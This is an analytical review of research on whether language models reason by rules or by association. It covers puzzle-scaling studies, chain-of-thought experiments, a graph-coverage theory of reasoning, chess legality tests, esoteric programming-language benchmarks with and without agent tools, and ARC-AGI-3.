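The best-known claim that reasoning models fail on long problems comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025). The paper used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
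| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the pattern |

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its long reasoning, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. On small puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to nearly zero.

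Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. When they were given the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping and only had to follow it, they still failed at about the same puzzle sizes.

Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models lack problem-solving abilities that generalise. Sinha and colleagues reply that the models had a correct plan, since they followed it for many moves, but then made mistakes in carrying it out. A constant error rate per move would produce something like a collapse in accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

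| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% accuracy per move | Success at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

But Apple's results do not fit a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. If its success rate was 95%, a constant error rate would give it about 66% with eight disks, but almost none of the solutions in its reasoning were correct at that size.

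The timing of the first mistake is also hard to explain. Claude typically made more than 100 correct moves before it with ten disks, but fewer than 50 with twelve. The shortest solution for twelve disks begins with the solution for ten, because the top ten disks have to go to the same peg first. So if Claude was attempting the shortest solution, it got moves wrong in the larger puzzle that it got right in the smaller one. Neither a fixed procedure nor a constant error rate would explain this. The size of the whole puzzle seems to have affected Claude's accuracy on the early moves.

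Claude also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few examples of larger versions of this puzzle, which would be an associative explanation. However, River Crossing also requires planning several trips ahead, while anyone who knows the method for the Tower of Hanoi can work out each move without searching.

### Objections and reruns

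Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude, blamed the design of the experiments. One objection was clearly right: Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles, since six or more pairs can't cross the river in a boat that holds three. They removed those cases but pointed out that most of the models had already failed with three pairs.

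Lawsen also argued that the models were running out of tokens or stopping early. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit fits the 4,095 moves of a twelve-disk solution but not the 8,191 moves of a thirteen-disk one. The models' accuracy collapsed at around eight disks, well before their solutions would have reached the limit. Lawsen attributed this to models cutting their answers short, and quoted one that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

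That explains some incomplete answers but not the wrong moves. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255, whereas an answer that only ended early would be correct up to where it stopped.

Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would solve the puzzle with fifteen disks. They did very well in a small number of trials, so they evidently knew the algorithm. But the program is a standard textbook exercise that they could have recalled, and writing it does not show that they could carry out the moves themselves.

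Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. Gemini still failed at around eight disks, so the length of the answer was not the main problem. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

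Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, had a model make one move at a time in a simulator that showed it the resulting position, but this did not delay the collapse either.

The results on River Crossing were very different. Gemini reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat that holds four, but this version only requires repeating an easy step. One pair can stay with the boat and ferry the other 99 across in turn, which takes 197 crossings and never separates anyone from their agent. Gemini had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, which cannot carry two whole pairs at once. Those puzzles have much shorter solutions, so the number of moves is a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle requires.

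People can also use language models to build systems that avoid this collapse. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system, MAKER, that combines several methods and solves the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which requires 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. A system that could not correct its errors would need an error rate below about one in 1.5 million moves to have even a 50% chance of success.

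All these puzzle results come from models released by 2025. In more recent tests on other tasks, models still struggle with long problems. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that frontier models still fail as problems require more successive steps, and that letting them run code largely prevents this. In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), which tests models on simulated scientific investigations, a strong model solved most of the short tasks but only 8 of 14 investigations with eight stages, while a reference solver completed 13. In preliminary trials with 12 to 20 stages, GPT-6.1 Sol solved at most two of eight.

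Those investigations require a model to plan and to remember earlier findings, so the failures do not show which ability is missing. Current AI systems also write long mathematical proofs despite these failures, so there is no single length at which models stop being able to reason.

### Training small models on only two operations

Tests of finished models leave open what their training data contained. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), at Arizona State University, avoided this problem in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training small models from scratch on two operations:

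- **Operation A** is the shift cipher with a shift of 13, so APPLE becomes NCCYR.
- **Operation B** moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA.

Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the model wrote down the intermediate result before its answer. In one test, the training data contained A then A, A then B, and B then A. The model solved every new example of these combinations, but only 0.01% of the problems that required B then B. It usually got the first step right and the second wrong. In the training data, A always followed a first step of B, and the model seems to have learned to apply A after B regardless of the second instruction.

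Another model was trained only on A then B. When tested on B then A, it always gave the right answer but wrote the steps in the order it had learned. The answer was right only because both orders give the same result, so APPLE becomes CCYRN either way.

Changing the length caused similar errors. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or deleting letters to make the total four. Models trained only on one-step problems could not solve two-step problems. Inserting, deleting or replacing symbols in the question also lowered accuracy.

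Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. Their experiments show that a network can write convincing steps without learning a general procedure, but there are several reasons to doubt that the same is true of large models.

In two of the tests, the training data did not include operation B, so no learner could have known what B meant. The test that required B twice was fair, but its training data did little to teach the model that operations could come in any order. Large models train on a vast range of procedures, and Lake and Baroni's 2023 results suggest that such variety helps a network learn to recombine what it knows.

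The small models also learned the missing combinations quickly when the researchers added them as only about 0.015% of further training data. This could mean that the models already had most of what they needed, or just that they were quick to pick up another pattern.

Zhao and colleagues found similar failures after training two larger models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, on their puzzles. This test is closer to the case that matters, but the narrow training data may have caused the same faults in these models. In a real-world example, a Gemini model correctly worked out that 1776 was a leap year and then said that it was a normal one. That example was soon out of date, since GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro both answered the question correctly, according to The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*.

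The paper also includes a theorem, which states roughly that

test error ≤ training error + a term that grows with the difference between training and test data

The theorem sets a maximum for the error. A model could therefore fail on unfamiliar data, but the theorem does not imply that it will, because a model that had learned the rule perfectly would also stay within that maximum.

### Can invalid steps lead to good answers?

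The model that wrote its steps in the wrong order still gave the right answer, so an answer can be right even when the chain of thought is wrong. In experiments that Millière and Buckner cite, training on nonsensical chains can even improve a model's performance. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) refers in its subtitle to the "unreasonable effectiveness of reasonless intermediate tokens".

One possible explanation is that the text helps the model in a way that doesn't depend on its meaning in English. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the tokens already written can carry the state of a calculation from one run of the model to the next, even if a reader would find the text wrong or meaningless. Another possibility is that the model answers directly from the question without using the text.

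Checking whether a chain is valid is therefore not enough to establish whether the model has a procedure. Researchers can test whether the written steps affect the answer by changing them while the model is working.

### Solutions as paths in a graph

In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (October 2026), Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari ran such an experiment as part of a broader theory. They describe pattern recognition and step-by-step reasoning as ends of a spectrum. A model's position on it depends on how much of the preceding text determines the next token.

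Suppose the last c tokens determine which tokens can come next. If c is small, a model can learn each step separately and join the steps in new ways. If c is large, it has to match a long stretch of text, and few of the possible stretches of that length will have appeared in training.

The theory represents a solution as a path from a starting node to an answer in a *de Bruijn graph*. Each node is a sequence of c tokens, and each edge adds a token at the end and drops the oldest one. With c = 2, for example, adding C to "A B" leads to "B C". The training data *covers* a solution if every edge on its path appears in at least one training example, even if no example contains the whole path.

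Suppose every solution has three steps. The first gives A or B, the second C or D, and the third E or F. Only the latest result affects what can come next, so c = 1.

start → A or B → C or D → E or F → end

There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 solutions. The graph has two edges from the start, four between the first and second steps, four between the second and third, and two to the end, which makes 12.

Now suppose the training data contains four solutions: ACE, ADF, BCF and BDE. Together, they include all 12 edges. A model that has learned these edges can produce ACF, which it has never seen, by taking A → C from the first example and C → F from the third. It can construct the other three missing solutions in the same way.

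If the third result depended on both earlier results, c would be 2, and the model would need all eight solutions in its training data. An example in which F follows B and C would not show that F can also follow A and C.

As solutions get longer, the number of possible solutions grows much faster than the number of edges. If each of n steps has two possible results, the graph has 4n edges but 2ⁿ solutions. For 20 steps, that is 80 edges and 1,048,576 solutions.

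Nadgir and colleagues prove a limit on how many random examples it takes to cover most solutions. If |E| is the number of edges, the expected number needed to cover at least a fraction 1 − ε of them is

P(ε) ≤ |E| / ε

For the graph with 20 steps, covering 90% of solutions takes at most 80 / 0.1 = 800 examples on average, which is less than 0.1% of solutions. For the graph with three steps, the limit is 120 examples, but there are only eight solutions, so the theorem is useful only for larger graphs.

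The proof is short. Let q be the share of all solutions that use a particular edge. The chance that t random examples all miss that edge is (1 − q)ᵗ. A solution remains uncovered only if the examples have missed at least one of its edges, so

expected uncovered share after t examples ≤ Σ q(1 − q)ᵗ

where the sum runs over all edges. For any one edge, adding q(1 − q)ᵗ over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives exactly 1. Adding the right-hand side over all t therefore gives |E|.

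Markov's inequality then implies that the probability of the uncovered share still being at least ε after t examples is at most the share's expected value divided by ε. Summing these probabilities over all t gives the expected number of examples needed, which is therefore at most |E| / ε. Intuitively, a rare edge may take a long time to appear, but few solutions need it.

For one family of graphs, the researchers also prove that short solutions contain every edge needed for much longer ones. A model could then learn all the steps from short problems and use them in long ones.

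In experiments with transformers trained on artificial graphs, the number of examples needed grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of edges. In some cases the models learned more than 95% of the solutions from about one in 100 billion of them. A solution counted as learned if the model gave it more than a tenth of the probability it would have if all solutions were equally likely, which is a fairly low standard.

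Another experiment suggests that these models learned specific transitions rather than an abstract rule. The researchers disguised the tokens with a code that changed from one block of text to the next. The underlying graph stayed the same, but the models needed many more examples, as if they had to learn each disguised transition separately.

### Writing down the current equation

To test the theory on more familiar problems, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122:

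1. Subtract 10 from both sides: −4(2x + 13) = −132.
2. Divide by −4: 2x + 13 = 33.
3. Subtract 13: 2x = 20.
4. Divide by 2: x = 10.

Once the model has written "2x = 20", it can continue without using anything before that equation. Writing the current equation after each operation therefore makes c small. The researchers trained other versions to write the equation less often, to list only the operations, or to give only the answer.

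| What the model learned to write | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The answer only | 56.4% |
| The operations, then the answer | 58.7% |
| Each operation and the resulting equation | 97.3% |

Writing a list of operations was barely better than writing no reasoning. The model that wrote each equation also did well when the researchers halved its training examples to compensate for its longer answers. However, its accuracy fell significantly on problems with more than 12 operations, the most in its training data. This is some evidence against the theory that short examples can prepare a model for much longer problems.

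Next, the researchers picked random points in a model's solution and replaced the operation it was about to write with another one, such as "add 5 to both sides". This is valid algebra and doesn't change the value of x, but a model that follows its own steps has to undo it.

The model that wrote each equation was far more accurate than the model that wrote only operations when the researchers didn't interfere. When they replaced 20% of the operations, the equation-writing model got 333 problems right and the operation-only model got 473. Problems with a changed step made up 26.4% of the equation-writing model's correct answers and 65.3% of the operation-only model's.

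The second model was less fragile because its answers depended less on what it wrote. Without interference, 16.6% of its correct answers followed incorrect steps, and with interference this rose to as much as 35%. For the model that wrote each equation, the figures were zero without interference and at most 3% with it. When the researchers inserted an equation from a different problem, models that wrote equations often solved the new equation instead. They used the latest line, as the theory predicts, and also carried its errors forward.

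Here the model that worked step by step was the more fragile one, which complicates critics' common argument that a model is pattern-matching if it fails after a small change. Neither model showed that it could apply rules reliably, since a competent student would both follow the steps and undo the unnecessary one.

A test with stories gave similar results. In a short example, Nicholas puts a harmonica in a canvas bag and leaves, and then Julia moves it to a leather pouch. The question is where Nicholas will look for it. The actual test stories each had 20 actions and several objects. A model that wrote down where everything was and what each person believed after every action scored 86.6%. One that retold each action and described only what had changed scored 43.8%, even though its answers were nearly as long. So the gain came from recording the full situation rather than from writing more.

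### How local is real reasoning?

Large models do not usually write a complete summary after each step, so it is less clear whether the theory applies to them. Nadgir and colleagues tested this by limiting the attention of Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B to the question and a fixed number of the most recent tokens.

The table shows how many recent tokens Qwen3-14B needed to keep 75% of its normal accuracy on three public benchmarks.

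| Benchmark | Recent tokens needed | Typical length of correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70 | About 1,000 tokens |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 400 | About 4,000 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 900 | About 6,000 |

As a control, the researchers let the model attend to the same number of randomly chosen earlier tokens. It then kept only 0%, 2% and 27% of its normal accuracy, so the most recent tokens were especially important. Qwen3-32B needed the same number of recent tokens or fewer.

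These results fit the idea that each step depends mainly on the question and the last few lines. They do not show that the steps follow rules, because all three benchmarks are public and a model could have memorised a solution and continued it from the question and a short piece of text. Limiting direct attention also may not remove all older information, since a network's internal activity for a recent token can carry traces of earlier tokens.

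The theorem makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the last c tokens determine which tokens can come next, that solutions never loop back to an earlier node, and that training examples are drawn evenly from all possible solutions. It also assumes that one example is enough to learn an edge, because it counts a solution as covered once each of its edges has appeared in training. Real training data is much less even, and real models sometimes forget or misapply what they have learned. The further result about short and long solutions applies only to specially constructed graphs.

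A larger gap is that counting edges does not explain how a model chooses the right step in a context it has not seen. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10³⁵⁰ possible sequences of 70 tokens. Only a tiny fraction would make sense, but that is still far too many for a training set to contain. A model working on real problems must therefore treat many different contexts as the same kind of step. For example, it may have to divide by 2 to solve 2x = 7,346 without having seen that equation before.

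## Rare and unfamiliar domains: chess positions, programming languages and new games

Rare domains with fixed rules help distinguish reasoning from association because the same rules apply in familiar and unfamiliar cases. A bishop moves diagonally in a famous opening and also in a position nobody has set up before. A system that knows the rules should follow them in both, while one that relies on association should make more mistakes in the unfamiliar position. A computer can also check chess moves and programs exactly, which avoids most of the doubts about meaning that complicate tests with riddles.

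The weakness of these tests is that unfamiliar cases are often harder too. Comparisons of common and rare words have the same problem, but an unfamiliar chessboard or programming language differs from a familiar one in many more ways.

### Familiar, scrambled and random chessboards

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, built three sets of 500 positions:

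- Familiar openings, each of which had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of over 2.7 million games between strong players.
- Scrambled openings, which came from ten random legal moves by each side. The researchers discarded any that appeared in the database.
- Random boards, with both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on squares chosen at random. Most would never arise in a real game, but the rules still determine which moves are legal.

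Each model received a position as a line of text and recommended one move. Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, then measured how much the move had cost:

loss = value of the position before the move − value after it

The unit is the centipawn, a hundredth of a pawn, so giving away a knight is a loss of about 300. A loss below 10 means the move was about as good as Stockfish's choice. The researchers capped the loss at 1,000 and gave illegal moves the full 1,000.

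| Model and reasoning setting | Illegal moves, familiar | Illegal moves, scrambled | Illegal moves, random | Loss, familiar | Loss, scrambled | Loss, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% | 648 | 893 | 989 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% | 175 | 514 | 849 |
| GPT-5, minimal | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% | 56 | 441 | 838 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, off | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% | 35 | 434 | 830 |
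| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| GPT-5, moderate | 0% | 0% | 12.4% | 9 | 70 | 287 |

Each model wrote its move in two notations. The GPT figures use the notation that gives the start and target squares, and the other figures use standard chess notation. The pattern is the same in both notations.

For comparison, the researchers also tested Leela Chess Zero, a neural network that learned chess by playing against itself, and a program that picked legal moves at random. With two seconds per move, Leela lost 25 centipawns on average and made no illegal moves. Without extended reasoning, the GPT models scored worse than the random player in every case except GPT-5 on familiar openings, mostly because illegal moves lowered their scores so much. When only legal moves were counted, GPT-5 at its minimal setting lost about a quarter as many centipawns as the random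 player on familiar openings, but did no better than the random player on random boards.

### Why the models broke the rules

Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their strongest evidence. Checking whether a move is legal takes no strategic skill, and the procedure is the same in every position. A player who knows the rules should therefore take longer on a strange board but not make more illegal moves. The researchers had no human players for comparison, but they cite an experiment in which novices and experts looked for checks on boards drawn in an unfamiliar notation. Both groups took longer than usual but made errors less than 1% of the time.

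This is a good argument, but the random boards test one rule far more often than the familiar openings do. A player in check, meaning their king is under attack, has to deal with the attack at once, which rules out most otherwise legal moves. The player to move was in check on 270 of the 500 random boards, 17 of the scrambled openings and only 2 of the familiar ones. A model that never noticed it was in check but otherwise followed every rule could make illegal moves on up to 54% of the random boards and at most 0.4% of the familiar openings, a difference unrelated to familiarity. Positions with a check produced 57% to 97% of the illegal moves on random boards, depending on the model.

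Checks don't fully explain the difference, because even on positions without a check, every model made more illegal moves on random boards than on scrambled openings. GPT-4o's rate rose from 32.7% on scrambled openings to 51.7% on random boards. These figures use standard notation, so they differ slightly from the table. Overlooking a check is also a failure to apply a rule, even if the model would overlook it just as often in a famous opening.

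The reasoning settings matter more, because the researchers used the lowest one each company offered in order to compare companies on similar terms. The prompt also asked only for a move and up to three sentences of explanation, which leaves little room to work through a task with several steps. The text describes each row of the board with letters for pieces and digits for empty squares, so "2k3p1" means two empty squares, a black king, three empty squares, a black pawn and one empty square. A model has to reconstruct the board from eight such rows, find where a piece can go, and make sure the move does not leave its own king under attack.

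With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made no illegal moves on the scrambled openings, and its illegal-move rate on random boards fell from 65.0% to 12.4%. Nearly all the remaining errors involved checks. It made illegal moves on 21.9% of the random boards with a check and 0.9% of those without one. It used an average of about 17,000 tokens on a random board, compared with 3,400 on a familiar opening. Apart from the errors involving checks, this is close to how Pleiss and colleagues expect a player who knows the rules to behave.

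Following the rules did not make GPT-5 a good player. On one random board, White was in check but could reach a winning position. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 made an illegal capture that left White in check. With moderate reasoning, it chose the same move as the random player, a legal capture that gave up the win and lost 992 centipawns.

Bad moves are weaker evidence than illegal ones, because the positions may differ in difficulty. Leela learned without human games, yet its average loss varied from 3.9 to 53.7 across the three sets, a factor of nearly 14. GPT-5's loss at the minimal setting was about 15 times as high on random boards as on familiar openings. That ratio is close to Leela's, so by itself it doesn't establish that GPT-5 depends on memorised positions.

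Pleiss and colleagues conclude that chains of thought act mainly as "amplifiers of memorization", because each 1,000 tokens of reasoning reduced GPT-5's loss by 22.5% on familiar openings but by only 3.8% on random boards. Measuring the reduction per token makes reasoning look less useful on random boards because they needed more tokens. In absolute terms, reasoning reduced the average loss by less than 50 centipawns on familiar openings and by more than 550 on random boards.

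The study also found that progress between model generations was slower on unfamiliar positions. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting, the average loss fell by about 70% on familiar openings and 6% on random boards. With moderate reasoning, the loss on random boards fell by about two-thirds.

Claude's illegal-move rate of 72.0% on random boards is probably too high, because the researchers limited its answers to 1,024 tokens. On 200 of those boards, Claude started explaining its reasoning instead of giving the move in the required format, and reached the limit. A cut-off answer that contained no legal move counted as illegal. Claude's rate was 54.3% on the other 300 boards, which may not be a typical sample.

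### A small network that solves chess puzzles

Some developers train language models specifically on chess and cite high puzzle scores as evidence that the models understand the game. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, tested that inference by building KinGPT, a network with only 25 million weights, trained solely on chess positions paired with their best moves.

The test used 600 positions from 300 puzzles in which the player to move can force checkmate in one, two or three moves. The best version of KinGPT found a correct move in 84.6% of the positions. ChessGPT, which has 3 billion weights and also trained on games, annotations and chess websites, found one in 27.9%. A high puzzle score therefore doesn't require a large model or any ability to discuss chess.

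Tang attributes the success of chess-trained models largely to pattern-matching, partly because KinGPT's ability depended so much on its training positions. A version trained on puzzles made legal moves 98.5% of the time and correct moves 81.7% of the time, compared with 28.3% and 2.2% for a version trained on positions from complete games.

However, the puzzle version had trained on 13.3 million positions and the other on about 55,000, so the amount of data could explain much of the gap. The puzzle version also had to generalise to some extent, because none of the test positions appeared in its training data. It may have learned what checkmates usually look like or learned part of a procedure for finding them, but we cannot tell which from its moves alone.

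### Eighty problems in five obscure languages

Programming lets researchers keep a problem the same while making its notation much rarer. For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 short problems, ranging from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. They asked five models to solve them in five esoteric languages, which programmers invented as jokes or challenges. In principle, each language can express any calculation that Python can.

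For each language, the table gives the number of projects tagged with it on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the best score any model achieved.

| Language | How it works | Tagged projects | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | An ordinary, widely used language | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands change a row of numbers | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any meaning | 125 | 0% |
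| Befunge-98 | The program is a grid, which the computer can follow in four directions | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Functions act on other functions, with no variables | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | The program is a play whose dialogue does the arithmetic | 11 | 2.5% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in Python. In the esoteric languages, no model solved anything above the easiest of the four difficulty levels, although every prompt included documentation for the language. GPT-5.4 got the top score of 11.2% by solving nine problems in Befunge-98 when it could see the results of its program and revise it up to five times. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

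Associative pattern-matching would produce the gap between Python and the other languages. But among the esoteric languages, accuracy did not always rise with frequency. The models did better in Befunge-98 than in Brainfuck, which has over 20 times as many tagged projects.

A fragment of Brainfuck shows why these languages are also hard to write. A program works on a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and a pointer marks the current cell. Suppose the first cell holds 5, the second holds 7, and the pointer is on the first. This code adds them:

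```
>[-<+>]<
```

1. The first `>` moves the pointer to the second cell.
2. The brackets repeat the commands inside them until the current cell is zero.
3. Each repetition subtracts 1 from the second cell, moves left, adds 1 to the first cell, and moves back.
4. After seven repetitions, the cells hold 12 and 0, and the last `<` returns the pointer to the first cell.

Python does the same with `a + b`. This fragment is only part of a solution, because Brainfuck reads and prints one character at a time. The digit 5 arrives as its character code, 53, and the program has to split 12 into a 1 and a 2 before printing it. Negative numbers and totals above 255 need more code.

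GPT-5.4's errors differed between languages. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, it usually wrote valid code that crashed or gave the wrong result. In the other three, 70% to 100% of its programs were invalid. Even when instructed to write only spaces, tabs and line breaks, models often added visible formatting marks or an English introduction. This looks like a habit from common programming languages interfering in a rare one.

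Sharma and Chopra argue that the difficulty of the languages alone should not reduce accuracy to almost nothing, since AI systems have solved olympiad problems and made mathematical discoveries. This is not a strong argument, because writing Brainfuck by hand is hard in a different way. It requires long, exact bookkeeping, and one misplaced symbol can ruin a program. One of the researchers wrote working solutions to most of the problems using the same documentation, so the tasks are feasible. But the researcher could test programs repeatedly, and the study did not measure how well other people would do.

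### The same problems with a workspace

Results changed dramatically when models could use tools. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) used the same 80 problems to test coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands. Both studies tested GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting.

| Language | GPT-5.4's best score without a workspace | GPT-5.4's score with a workspace |
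|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% |

GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% with the workspace. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 66.3%, GPT-5.4 mini 32.5%, Claude Haiku 4.5 24.7% and Kimi K2.5 11.3%.

The studies differed in several ways at once:

| | Sharma and Chopra | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
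| Running programs | Not at all, or once after each of a few attempts | As often as the agent wanted |
| Attempts | One answer, or a first answer and up to five revisions | Three submissions, with unlimited testing beforehand |
| Test cases | Shown to the model when it revised a program | Hidden, so agents had to make up their own |
| Memory | Each problem separate | All 80 problems in one session, with files kept throughout |
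| Output limit | 32,000 tokens per answer | 32,000 tokens per turn, over many turns |
| Languages | Five | Four, because the program that runs Unlambda was too slow |

The most successful agents often avoided writing code directly in the obscure languages. When Opus first tried to add two integers in Brainfuck, it wrote 1,884 characters by hand, and the program failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed every test. For Whitespace, Opus wrote an 84-line translator before attempting the first problem, so it could write visible instructions and have the translator convert them to spaces and tabs.

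A Brainfuck generator gives the cells names and keeps track of the pointer. To get from cell 3 to cell 10, for example, it outputs seven `>` commands. Functions for copying, comparing and printing numbers build on this one, and the agent can reuse them in later problems. In one session, Opus reused its method for greatest common divisors to find least common multiples:

lcm(a, b) = a / gcd(a, b) × b

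The agent divided first to keep the numbers small. To work this out, it had to combine parts it had built earlier, which takes more than finding a similar finished program.

Sharma and colleagues tested how much the generators mattered by having the two best agents write them in other languages or work without them. The table shows how many of the 80 Brainfuck problems each agent solved.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
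|---|---|---|
| Generator in Python | 64 | 79 |
| Generator in JavaScript | 63 | 77 |
| Generator in Rust | 55 | 79 |
| No generator | 27 | 29 |

Both agents also did much worse in Befunge-98 without generators. The ban probably exaggerates the generators' importance, because enforcing it meant taking away the agents' command line, which is useful for other things too. Even without generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems by writing the code directly, compared with 5 in the earlier study, so the generators account for much but not all of its improvement.

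Sharma and colleagues then tried to pass the strategy on to weaker agents. Some received written advice to build a generator, reuse its parts and test everything. Others received both the advice and working helper code, mostly taken from Opus's sessions, for tasks such as assigning cells and printing decimal numbers. The code contained no solutions to the problems. The figures are again out of 80.

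| Agent and language | No help | Written advice | Advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could use the machinery once they had it, but could not build it from a description. Haiku could do neither. Letting agents run more test programs helped Opus in both languages and Sonnet in Befunge-98, but Haiku solved hardly anything however many tests it ran.

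### Is translation reasoning?

The agents' use of Python is partly evidence for association. They turned an unfamiliar task into the kind of programming most common in their training data, and without Python the best agents solved only about a third of the Brainfuck problems. They may also have seen similar code generators in training.

Even when writing in Python, an agent still had to work out how to represent numbers in Brainfuck's cells and write functions that behaved correctly for any input. In one recorded session, Opus traced a failure to overflow and negative numbers, then redesigned the generator to store each decimal digit in its own cell, along with a sign. Fixing an error by working out which rule of the language caused it is hard to describe as pure association, even if each line of Python resembles something in the training data.

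The finished generator applies rules in Shea's sense, because it translates a given instruction the same way in every program. But the network could still have produced the generator from associations between programming problems and pieces of code.

It is also unclear whether work done with tools is the model's own reasoning. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can be part of a person's mind if it plays the role that memory usually plays. On that view, the relevant system would be the model together with its files and tools. The earlier study is more informative about what the network can do unaided.

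Tang paired RedPajama, a general language model with 3 billion weights, with a chess engine that rejected illegal or poor moves and explained why. Within ten tries per position, RedPajama's share of positions with a legal move rose from 19.3% to 95.3%, and its share with a correct move rose from 1.2% to 21.2%. The feedback clearly helped, since ten tries without it gave only 50.8% and 2.0%. But the engine determined which moves were legal and which were good, so the improvement is weak evidence of how well RedPajama could apply the rules of chess.

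Python and the Brainfuck interpreter contained no such knowledge of the problems and ran whatever program the agent wrote, even if it was wrong. All six agents could run code, yet their averages ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%, so most of the difference must come from the models and the software that connects them to their tools. The best agents worked out the strategy and debugged the programs, and the computer then produced thousands of symbols without error.

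A programmer who uses a compiler may likewise understand the problem but be unable to write the machine code by hand. Tools, like the pencil and paper in Fodor and Pylyshyn's check, can reveal a competence that a test without them would miss, but they cannot show that the network could carry out every step by itself.

### Games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Unlike chess and programming languages, which have written rules, these games come with no stated rules or goal, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. A player has to try actions, watch what changes, work out what counts as winning, and then plan how to get there. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* presents this as a test of whether AI agents can adapt to new environments as they go.

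When the benchmark came out in March 2026, frontier models scored below 1%. Pleiss and colleagues cite that result as evidence that the models have trouble generalising. Low scores would also be expected if the models relied on familiar material.

The low scores were partly a memory problem. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol played with two new settings. One kept the model's earlier reasoning as it played, and the other condensed old material to make room for new. In one game, no frontier model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six with the new settings. A model that loses its earlier reasoning after each move may have to rediscover the rules repeatedly, so the original scores were a poor measure of whether it could infer them.

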